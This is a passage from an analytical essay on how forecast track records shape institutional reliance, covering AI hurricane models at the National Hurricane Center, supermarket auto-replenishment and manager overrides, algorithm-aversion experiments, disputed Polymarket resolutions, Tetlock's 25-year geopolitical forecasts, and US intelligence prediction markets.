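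The AI models predicted storm tracks about as accurately as the best existing models. Their wind speed forecasts were worse than those of a simple formula based on the storm's recent behaviour and the average behaviour of past storms, because the AI models almost always predicted that the storm would weaken within a day. In three cases, the oldest of the four models predicted winds of more than 500 knots, over twice the speed of any hurricane on record. DeMaria and colleagues dropped these three from their sample of more than 1,200 forecasts, reasoning that even a cursory check would have caught them. That is reasonable for judging how much the models would help a human forecaster, but a full track record has to include these errors, and they would matter a great deal to anyone who planned to publish a model's output unchecked.

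In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about the new AI tools and building trust in them. The center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, including one that Google DeepMind developed in partnership with it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a test of that model on storms from 2023 and 2024, using only information available beforehand. The model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

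The 2025 season then provided a live test. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km), from Cangialosi and colleagues' figures. The "no-skill" column shows the errors of a formula that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion, not the surrounding weather.

| Ocean and lead time | No-skill formula | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
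|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 71.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had a skill of 77% (1 − 66.5/293.5), against 72% for the official forecast, even though the official forecasters could see the model's latest available output before issuing their own forecast. For wind speed, the two tied in the Atlantic at three days, with an average error of 14.6 knots, and the official forecast was more accurate in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 10.5 knots against 12.9.

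Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so these samples contain fewer independent forecasts than their totals suggest. DeMaria and colleagues treat forecasts less than 18 hours apart as correlated, which reduces the 103 three-day forecasts to roughly 34 independent ones, and possibly fewer if a model happens to suit one long-lived storm. Results from a second season are therefore valuable. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, and its wind speed errors were about the same.

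When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the hurricane center's blended forecast, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

### What forecasters still decide

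The center's own figures show that at least one individual model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast at most lead times in 2025, although Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. Publishing DeepMind's forecasts instead would have improved the center's three-day Atlantic track forecasts by 18%, which suggests that accuracy is not all that matters.

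One reason it didn't is consistency. The center updates its forecast every six hours, and a model's predicted track can swing back and forth between updates. Forecasters prefer to adjust the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was the most accurate overall but swung back and forth early on, while the official forecast shifted steadily east.

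Forecasters also decide which models to rely on for a given storm and how to combine them. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, argues in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists matter more than ever, partly because they can use live data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's structure. They then have to turn a predicted track into warnings about wind and flooding for particular places.

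Blending makes it easier to start relying on a new model. Suppose two models have the same typical error and no bias, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either model alone. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.87, a 13% reduction. DeMaria and colleagues found that adding the AI models to the center's blend for 2023 cut its track errors by up to 11% at the longer lead times, equivalent to more than five years of normal progress in official five-day forecasts. The center could benefit from the new models without first showing that they were better than the old ones. It added DeepMind's model to some of its standard blends in 2026.

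The center relies heavily on AI models but does not have institutional trust in them, because its specialists reconsider the models every six hours. The specialists are also accountable for the resulting forecasts. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, the center has annual targets for track and wind error in its two-day Atlantic forecasts. It missed both in 2025, with a track error of 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52 and a wind error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10.

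### How a shop orders yoghurt

Retailers come closer to institutional trust because software places or recommends far more orders than anyone could examine. In the simplest kind of automated replenishment, a shop might expect to sell 40 tubs of yoghurt before the next delivery and want 12 more in reserve. It needs 52 tubs and has 15 on the shelf, so it is 37 short. Because the supplier packs tubs in cases of 12, the software orders four cases, or 48 tubs.

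Suppose the shop then sells 50 tubs, ten more than the forecast. The software corrects itself by moving its forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (sales − old forecast)

With α = 0.2, the next forecast is 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. A larger α makes the forecast adapt faster, but it also lets a single busy day change the forecast too much. Real systems also account for seasons, promotions and holidays, but follow the same cycle of forecast, order, sale, error and correction.

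The feedback is fast and plentiful but imperfect. The shop had 63 tubs to sell. If customers had wanted 80, the till would have recorded only 63 sales, and the software would have underestimated demand unless someone had also recorded that the shelf was empty. A shop that always orders too little could keep producing records that seem to justify its low forecasts. Like Hogarth's typhoid doctor, the software influences the outcomes that people use to judge it.

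### When people override the software

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose store managers could change the orders that software recommended. Their data covered orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five stores. If each combination produced one outcome a week, the five stores would yield about a million outcomes a year, though fewer of them would be independent, because a heatwave or a holiday affects many products at once.

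Despite all this feedback, managers systematically changed the recommendations. They moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones, especially for products with features such as large cases relative to daily sales or limited shelf space. The study concludes that these changes added value because managers considered factors the software ignored, and it uses their behaviour to devise a better automated system. The managers objected to what the software was designed to minimise, so a more accurate sales forecast would not have resolved their objection.

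Other overrides look less sensible. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, store managers tended to delay ordering when the software recommended it and to rush into ordering when it did not.

The effect of overriding a software forecast depends on what relevant information people have that the software lacks. Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared companies' computer-generated demand forecasts, and the versions planners had adjusted by hand, with actual demand. In most of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, which makes sense if planners made them for a definite reason, such as a promotion. Small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic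 about sales.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that letting merchants at a car parts retailer override a data-driven tool lowered profits overall, even though merchants may know things that are missing from the data. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) uses the experiment to suggest that buyers could apply their knowledge of the market to choose which products to stock, and an algorithm could then decide how much of each to send to every store.

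The hurricane center's preference for gradual changes is also an override. It reduces accuracy, as merchants' overrides reduce profit, but forecasters have stated their reason for it, and the center publishes how much accuracy it loses.

### Does feedback itself make people rely on a machine?

*From Binary to Bilingual* (2025), which describes the US National Weather Service's use of AI for translation, takes the usual view that good experiences with a machine strengthen people's trust in it and bad ones can erode that trust quickly. Any forecaster of uncertain events will provide both, because even a machine whose 70% forecasts of rain are perfectly calibrated will seem wrong on three in ten of the days it gives that forecast.

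Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, who in some cases was the participant. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen its errors were less willing to use it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human. This reluctance is known as *algorithm aversion*. Feedback reduced reliance on the better forecaster, apparently because people forgave human errors more readily.

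Filiz and colleagues (2021) found the reverse with repeated decisions. In each of many rounds, participants forecast whether share prices would rise or fall, and they could use an algorithm that was usually better than they were. They had money at stake and learned after every round whether they had been right. As the rounds went by, they became more willing to use the algorithm.

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Plausibly, a few vivid errors put people off, but over many rounds people also learn how often they are wrong themselves. If so, a little feedback may be worse than none, and frequency matters because it gets people past the early disappointments. A proper test would vary only the number of rounds.

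Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people are less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome it forecasts is inherently hard to predict. Their explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose a person's displeasure is the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average displeasure of only ½ × √10, or about 1.6. This person will choose the human for the chance of a perfect answer. If the task were easier and the algorithm were always off by 1, it would cause a displeasure of 1, and the person would choose it instead.

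Forecasts of war are likely to stay very uncertain however good the forecaster becomes, so people might reject the best available machine even if a long record proved that it was the best.

Weather services score every human and machine forecast and compare the season's averages, whereas the participants in these experiments had to rely on memory. Hogsett says the center avoids judging a new tool by one success or failure. A specialist who remembers a model's terrible miss still has to consider the 102 other forecasts in the sample. The experiments show how individuals react to watching a machine err, but an institution can adopt rules that limit the effect of such reactions. Frequent outcomes are useful partly because they provide the data needed to apply those rules.

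### Rival explanations

Weather and retail differ from foreign policy in many ways besides the amount of feedback. Their decisions may be less important or easier to reverse, people may agree more about what they want, and scientists understand the atmosphere far better than they understand governments. Any of these differences could explain why institutions rely on machine forecasts in weather and retail.

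Hurricane forecasting helps separate the effect of a model's record from other reasons for relying on it. The same AI models predict a storm's track and its strength, and the stakes, the forecasters' goals, their understanding of the model and their chances to revise are much the same for both. Yet DeMaria and colleagues concluded that forecasters could use the models' tracks directly but needed to correct the wind speeds first. In 2026 Lowry was still warning readers about wind speeds from ECMWF's AI ensemble, although ECMWF's AI model had predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's the year before. The warning seems justified, since *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that even models fine-tuned for operational use predict winds that are too weak in cyclones. The two kinds of forecast differed mainly in their measured error, so the record does seem to guide reliance. But forecasters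 can check track and strength against outcomes equally often, so the comparison cannot show how much the frequency of feedback matters.

Forecasters use machine models even for hurricanes, so small stakes can't be the only reason institutions rely on them. Small stakes could explain the yoghurt case, where a bad order leaves the shop with a few unsold tubs. In October 2025, four days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall in Jamaica, the center predicted that a major hurricane would cross the west of the island. According to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, that forecast was only 11 nautical miles out. DeepMind's model, which forecasters were using in its first season, predicted the storm's track better than any other individual model. The forecasters limited their reliance on it by treating it as one source among several.

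Agreement about goals appears to matter a great deal. Everyone involved wants a storm's predicted track to match the real one, even if they disagree about whom to evacuate. In supermarkets, the managers' goals differed somewhat from the software's, and they changed its orders despite having many daily outcomes to learn from. Feedback can show that a sales forecast was accurate, but it can't settle what the shop should be trying to achieve. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* says that managers in companies can sometimes outperform a sophisticated model, but that colleagues with competing interests may undo the improvement.

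Known physics explains less of institutions' reliance on AI weather models than it first appears to, because the models don't solve the equations of the atmosphere and forecasters cannot say why a model made a particular prediction. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", but the center began using the models anyway. Even Google DeepMind does not fully understand how its model predicts a storm's strength so well from such coarse data.

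AI weather forecasts still depend on physics. Physics-based models helped produce the data that the AI models were trained on, and they supply the starting point for each new forecast. Forecasters can also compare AI forecasts with those from physics-based models, which have different weaknesses. Because the laws of the atmosphere do not change, forecasters have reason to expect a model that did well last season to do well in the next, provided that its inputs stay the same. The climate does change, however, so past conditions are an imperfect match for future ones.

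Forecasters can also correct mistakes easily. The hurricane center issues a new forecast six hours later, and a shop can change its next order. Institutions can reverse the decision to adopt a model as well. ECMWF kept its physics-based system running and could have returned to it, so it was less risky to start using AIFS before anyone had seen how it handled every kind of weather. People on the coast have a much harder time reversing their decisions, since a family that stays home because of a wrong forecast may have no time to leave when the next one comes out.

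The value of being able to reverse decisions easily also depends partly on feedback, because an institution can correct a mistake only once it has noticed it. A shop that orders too much yoghurt finds out within days. If it took ten years to find out, it could change its order just as easily, but until then it would have no reason to.

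## What makes geopolitical and long-range forecasts hard to score?

A foreign ministry that forecasts the effect of sanctions may wait ten years for the outcome, and its staff may then disagree about what it was. A shop, by comparison, can count its unsold yoghurt within days, and nobody will dispute the count. Delay tends to add to ambiguity because the wording of a forecast fits the world less well as the world changes.

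### Would a clairvoyant need to ask?

Researchers can check the wording of a forecasting question with the *clairvoyance test*. A question passes if someone who could see the future, but not read the researchers' minds, could answer it without asking what they meant. "Will the airport's gauge collect more than 0.2 mm of rain tomorrow?" passes, while "Will tomorrow be a nice day?" fails. Tetlock and colleagues blame such failures on whoever wrote the question.

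Suppose an adviser tells an official that sanctions will work against a neighbouring state that is enriching uranium. Even a clairvoyant who could see every tanker leaving the neighbour's ports and every meeting of its cabinet couldn't say whether the adviser is right without knowing what the sanctions are for, how much must change, and by when. The official's government may want to stop the enrichment, bring the neighbour to the negotiating table, or show other states the consequences of a weapons programme.

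The adviser could replace the claim with questions that the clairvoyant can answer:

- Will the neighbour's crude oil exports average less than 500,000 barrels a day in 2028, according to a named statistical agency?
- Will its foreign minister meet the official's foreign minister for talks on enrichment before 1 January 2029?
- Will international inspectors report by 31 December 2028 that it has stopped enriching uranium above 5%?

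These three questions are much easier to score, but they leave out much of the original claim. The claim that sanctions worked implies that they caused something, but the neighbour might stop enriching uranium because its leader died. It might also do something that none of the questions covers, such as buying a finished weapon from abroad. If exports collapse and the ministers meet but the enrichment continues, the adviser can still call the sanctions a success and her critics can call them a failure, even though they agree on all three answers.

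In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere describes a partial remedy from the think tank CSET. Researchers ask several overlapping questions that each capture part of the vague idea, then combine the answers into an index. The official could decide today that enrichment counts for 60% of success and the other two questions for 20% each. Her colleagues would still argue about what "work" means, but before anyone knew which definition would favour whom. The remedy costs more, forecasters can find near-identical questions dull, and some ideas remain vague however many questions people ask.

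### A "permanent" peace

Even people with a lot of money at stake can fail to write a question that can be resolved without judgment. In 2026 the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether the United States and Iran, which were at war, would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the rules, under which an agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, but not if it was explicitly temporary.

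In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. According to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end" to military operations and committed both sides to reach a final agreement within 60 days. People who had bet "yes" pointed to the word "permanent". People who had bet "no" replied that a deal is interim if it leaves the final agreement to later talks.

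They also disagreed about the date. The largest sum, about $177 million, was on a deadline of 15 June. President Trump had called the deal complete on 14 June, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed it, but Trump did not formally sign until 17 June. Even a forecaster with perfect foresight who had read every draft of the memorandum would have had to ask Polymarket what it meant by "explicitly temporary".

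Polymarket refers such disputes to UMA, a separate platform where holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the answer. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they commit, and the winning side receives some of the losing side's tokens. UMA's voters chose "yes". A bettor who had lost about $2,300 analysed the vote and found that seven of the 565 voters controlled just over half the voting power. He also linked at least three accounts that voted "yes" to bets on "yes".

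The seven large holders may not have changed the result. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported, while voting was still open, that more than 99% of the voting power backed "yes". If that share held, "yes" would have won easily without their votes. But the near-unanimity is weak evidence that "yes" was the right reading, because the payment scheme rewards people for voting with the majority. A small holder who favoured "no" therefore had a reason to vote with the large holders. Her vote would then add no evidence, just as the disciples' agreement with the guru adds none in Goldman's example.

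American strikes on Iran resumed on 7 July, about three weeks after the deadline. A week later, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), neither government had formally declared the memorandum void, and each accused the other of violating it first. The ruling could still be right, because the bet was about what the governments agreed to, not whether the peace would last. But an official would have cared mainly about whether it would last. A forecaster who had put the chance of a permanent peace deal at 10% would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the vote settled the bet as "yes" and 0.01 if it settled it as "no".

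Polymarket had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, after American special forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Quartz reported that Polymarket refused to count the raid as an invasion because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but even a complete record of the raid would not have shown what he intended.

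A few wrong verdicts can make it much harder to tell which forecaster is better. In the earlier rain example, A forecasts 70%, B forecasts 60% and the true chance is 70%. Showing that A is better takes about 520 outcomes. If judges record the wrong outcome 5% of the time, at random, the recorded frequency of rain drops to 68% and the number of outcomes needed rises to about 1,500. With a 10% error rate, it rises to nearly 14,000. Above 12.5%, the recorded frequency falls below 65%, which is closer to B's forecast than to A's, so the worse forecaster will score better in the long run.

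Rulings on questions about peace deals and invasions could plausibly be wrong, or at least arguable, one time in ten, which is more often than anyone misreads a rain gauge. If the error rate were above the threshold, adding more questions would not help.

### Precise questions and useful ones

Another way to handle a vague question is to name trusted judges in advance. The forecaster writes down the imprecise claim, perhaps with examples of what would satisfy it, and the judges later decide whether it came true. Luke Muehlhauser discusses this "human judge" approach in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review he wrote for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts.

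Open Philanthropy gives the example of a Metaculus question on whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its new nuclear technology generated excess heat. Two named people were to decide, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote.

Using judges makes almost any claim scorable, but the forecaster then also has to predict what the judges will find convincing and whether they will still be willing to serve when the forecast comes due, which is a serious worry with a 25-year forecast. Muehlhauser adds that the approach is often too expensive. It also requires judges whom both sides accept, and these can be hard to find in a foreign policy dispute because the people who know most may have recommended the policy.

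Most forecasters therefore have to choose between questions that are easy to score and questions that matter to a decision. Muehlhauser reports that Open Philanthropy's staff usually stated their forecasts about grants imprecisely, because being precise about the most important factors would have been nearly impossible or far too much work, so they could not score many of those forecasts.

Sempere's example, by contrast, is a question from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress about how many language-processing papers researchers would post to a particular online archive between 2021 and 2030. Anyone can count the papers, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on the number. Sempere suggests questions closer to decisions, such as whether a given line of safety research will succeed, but admits that they might be worse forecasting questions.

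This trade-off limits what a good track record can show. Even if a forecaster had an excellent record of predicting oil exports and meeting dates, the official would still have to judge whether the forecaster can also predict if sanctions will work.

### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

To measure the accuracy of 20-year forecasts, researchers can start an experiment and wait 20 years, or grade forecasts made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried the second approach. He looked for existing studies of forecasts that ran for ten years or more, and commissioned a new study that aimed to cover at least 400 such forecasts. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from this material.

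Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 included no standard of accuracy for "reliable". Another from the same year was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The wording may have seemed clear enough in 1964, when nobody had a network to compare it with.

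Some of the old forecasts can be checked against measurements. One from 1972 predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

Other forecasts were worded precisely, but suitable data for checking them were missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The commissioned study found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people only from the age of 15. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years. The same problem can certainly arise with forecasts about less public subjects, such as secret weapons programmes.

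Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" do not help much, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

Finally, these forecasts usually had no baseline to be compared with. A forecaster who said in 2000 that the world would have more than five billion people in 2010 would have been right, but would have shown little skill, because it already had about six billion. A straight line through past data or a poll of educated people at the time would have served as a baseline, but hardly anyone had collected such forecasts, and it is difficult to construct a fair baseline afterwards, when everyone knows the answers.

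Muehlhauser doubts that most of these forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises had gone back to check the results. He concludes that we know little about how accurate long-range forecasts are, which is different from knowing that they are inaccurate. Apart from missing data, most of these faults were avoidable, since someone in the 1980s could have written precise questions with probabilities and a baseline, to be scored later.

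### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, almost as an afterthought to Tetlock's larger study of expert political judgment. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession or a shift in the boundary between two states.

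The researchers chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They also left out states such as Iceland, which would have made the questions too easy.

Four of the 13 people in 1988 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders. The comparison group consisted of well-educated generalists. The table gives Brier scores averaged across all three time horizons.

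| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts clearly did better than the non-experts, with skill of about 0.5 relative to the base rate, compared with about 0.2. This is impressive because the base-rate forecasts relied on knowing how many states would acquire the bomb by 2013, which nobody could have known in 1988. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

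On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but expertise made no significant difference, and the non-experts' score was slightly better.

The study has less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests, because many of the forecasts depend on the same events. The five changes in nuclear status come from only three countries, since Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both starting years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The study's significance test compares the two groups on 126 combinations of country, starting year and time horizon, but a 10-year and a 25-year forecast about Pakistan depend on the same weapons tests. The nine border changes also overlap, with Ethiopia involved in three and Russia and Serbia in two each.

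### If history had gone slightly differently

With so few events, a single disputed or narrowly avoided one could change the conclusion. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts under different assumptions, including different readings of ambiguous cases. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so it could arguably be counted as a nuclear state well before 1998. Counting it as one from 1988 to 1993 did not change the experts' or non-experts' five-year scores, to two decimal places. When the disputed border between China and India was counted as changed, both groups' 25-year border scores rose from 0.15 to 0.17.

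The researchers also tested assumptions about luck by asking colleagues which alternative histories of proliferation were at least moderately plausible. Only one emerged, in which Iran acquired nuclear weapons. Counting Iran as a nuclear state from 2008 to 2022 slightly increased the experts' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya were also counted as nuclear states, everyone's scores were much worse and the lead fell to 0.36. The result for proliferation therefore does not depend on whether Iran's near miss is counted.

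The results for forecasts of nuclear war were far more sensitive to a single event. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, and the experts' average score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for the non-experts (lower is better). If one had broken out before 2007, the non-experts would have scored better, with 0.73 against the experts' 0.85.

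Sempere points out that forecasters who put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0% will outscore those who correctly put it at 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. An institution that promoted forecasters on their scores might spend decades promoting those who underestimate the risk.

Besides the small samples, Tetlock and colleagues list other weaknesses in the study, including poor measures of expertise, which relied on what people said about their own careers, and a rushed schedule that left about a minute for each country. The probability scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero. As a result, 65% of judgments were zero. The researchers also acknowledge asking fairly easy questions in a fairly calm period of history.

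They think the deepest problem is that history happens only once, so nobody can tell whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller.

### Is long-range forecasting futile?

In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". Sceptics go further and argue that such forecasting is impossible because political systems are so sensitive that a small event can change the course of history, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of the three fertilised eggs. They argue that nobody can measure all these small events or tell whether their effects will fade or grow, and they therefore attribute a good long-range forecasting record to luck.

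Their opponents, whom Tetlock and colleagues call "meliorists", accept that much of politics is like this but think that some of it is more stable. They compare the forecaster to an engineer assessing houses on a hillside, who can't say when a given house will slide down but can judge which houses are at greater risk from the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Similarly, states that want a bomb need a weapons programme, which takes years to build, and other states often push back in predictable ways.

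One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The researchers chose this example in hindsight, but they say the pattern of forecasts suggests that most of the proliferation experts reasoned similarly.

The experts still did better when Tetlock and colleagues restricted the comparison to harder cases, such as the three countries that did acquire the bomb. This addresses the objection that the experts merely scored points on easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, which anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 could have ruled out. It is harder to rule out that proliferation may be a lucky exception, since the result covers one subject over one quarter of a century, and the border results fit the sceptical view that expertise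 adds nothing at long range.

Meliorists can explain the border results by pointing out that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than why states break up. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the scores. Someone would probably also have found an explanation if the border experts had won and the proliferation experts had lost.

Tetlock and colleagues want both camps to commit to predictions before the next study. In their example, sceptics bet that the advantage of expertise beyond five years is zero, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and meliorists bet on 0.20, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result of 0.40 would then be a very bad miss for the sceptics, at four times their margin, and a moderate one for the meliorists. The border result, about 0.08 in the non-experts' favour, would fit the sceptics' bet better. But these bets are hypothetical,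 and the researchers chose the numbers after they knew both results.

The current evidence counts against the claim that all forecasting beyond five years is futile, because even the non-experts beat the base rate over 25 years on both topics. It is much weaker evidence about any particular kind of expert, and weaker still about topics that change quickly. A new test of 25-year forecasts, if started today, would not produce results until 2051.

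## When geopolitical forecasters earned a good record, did governments use them?

Many questions about world politics resolve within a year, unlike the 25-year forecasts. Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence agencies sponsored two large experiments that collected and scored forecasts on such questions. The outcomes were usually known within months, and the organisers worded most questions carefully enough that there was little dispute about the answers. Officials now had a chance to find forecasters with a good track record, if that was all they needed before relying on them.

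### A market and a tournament

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network, where staff and contractors with top-secret clearance traded shares in future events. A share in a North Korean nuclear test might be worth 100 points if the test took place by a given date and nothing if it didn't. If the share traded at 60 points, the market's estimate of the chance of a test was roughly 60%. An analyst who put the chance at 80% could buy at 60 and expect to gain 20 points, and her purchase would raise the price slightly. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. The number of outcomes was far smaller, because many people forecast the same events.

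The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, helped launch the market. It also ran a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers recruited volunteers, asked them for probabilities directly, and competed to find the best way to combine the answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers to use base rates, put some of them into teams, and gave more weight to people with good records. Each year it grouped the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

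The project also made its combined forecasts more extreme. Each volunteer had seen only part of the evidence, so if many leaned towards "yes" for different reasons, their combined evidence would justify more confidence than any one of them felt. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* gives an example in which an average of 80% became 95%, and an average of 30% became 15%. This roughly squares the odds, since an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and odds of 16 to 1 are a 94% chance.

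*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of their daily forecasts. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts the same question again every day, and because someone who always said "no" would also do well if most of the events never happened. The project also beat a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%, which is better evidence of its skill.

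### Were they better than intelligence reports?

These forecasts were hard to compare with ordinary intelligence analysis because US intelligence agencies did not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser note this gap in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, and say many practitioners defended it by calling such assessment impossible or unwise.

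In the IARPA-funded *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) got around the problem by turning predictions in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports into 99 questions for the prediction market. For example, analysts might have written with "moderate confidence" that a country was at greater risk of internal violence, and the matching question might be whether clashes between two named groups would kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. Since the reports seldom gave numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied.

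The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.42 for the reports and 0.30 for the market. The market had the advantage of more recent news, but when the analysts reading the reports also considered current events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.39. Many of the reports were also very vague. For 83 of the questions, at least two analysts had read the report, and in 22 of these cases their estimates of the probability it implied differed by at least 50 percentage points.

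The market itself showed little skill on these questions. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Forecasting 18% every time would have given an average error of about 0.30, the same as the market's, although it would have required knowing the base rate in advance. The study also mostly took the market's forecasts early in the life of each question, when they are hardest to get right. The market's discrimination was good: all six events that it rated above 80% happened, and only one of the 33 that it rated below 20% did. But its calibration was poor, since only four of the 15 events that it put at around 70% happened.

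David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, disputed the study's main conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019). He used the study's data to make a comparison that the study had not reported. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
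| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |

Five analysts working alone did about as well as the market, so the market's advantage over the reports may not have come from the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also doubts that the readers could set their own opinions aside when they estimated what a report implied. Across the five, accuracy in their own forecasts and accuracy in these estimates had a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readers answered different sets of questions, and anyone who got hard ones would tend to score badly on both tasks. But Mandel's doubt is reasonable, and if he is right, the reports' scores partly reflect the readers' own opinions.

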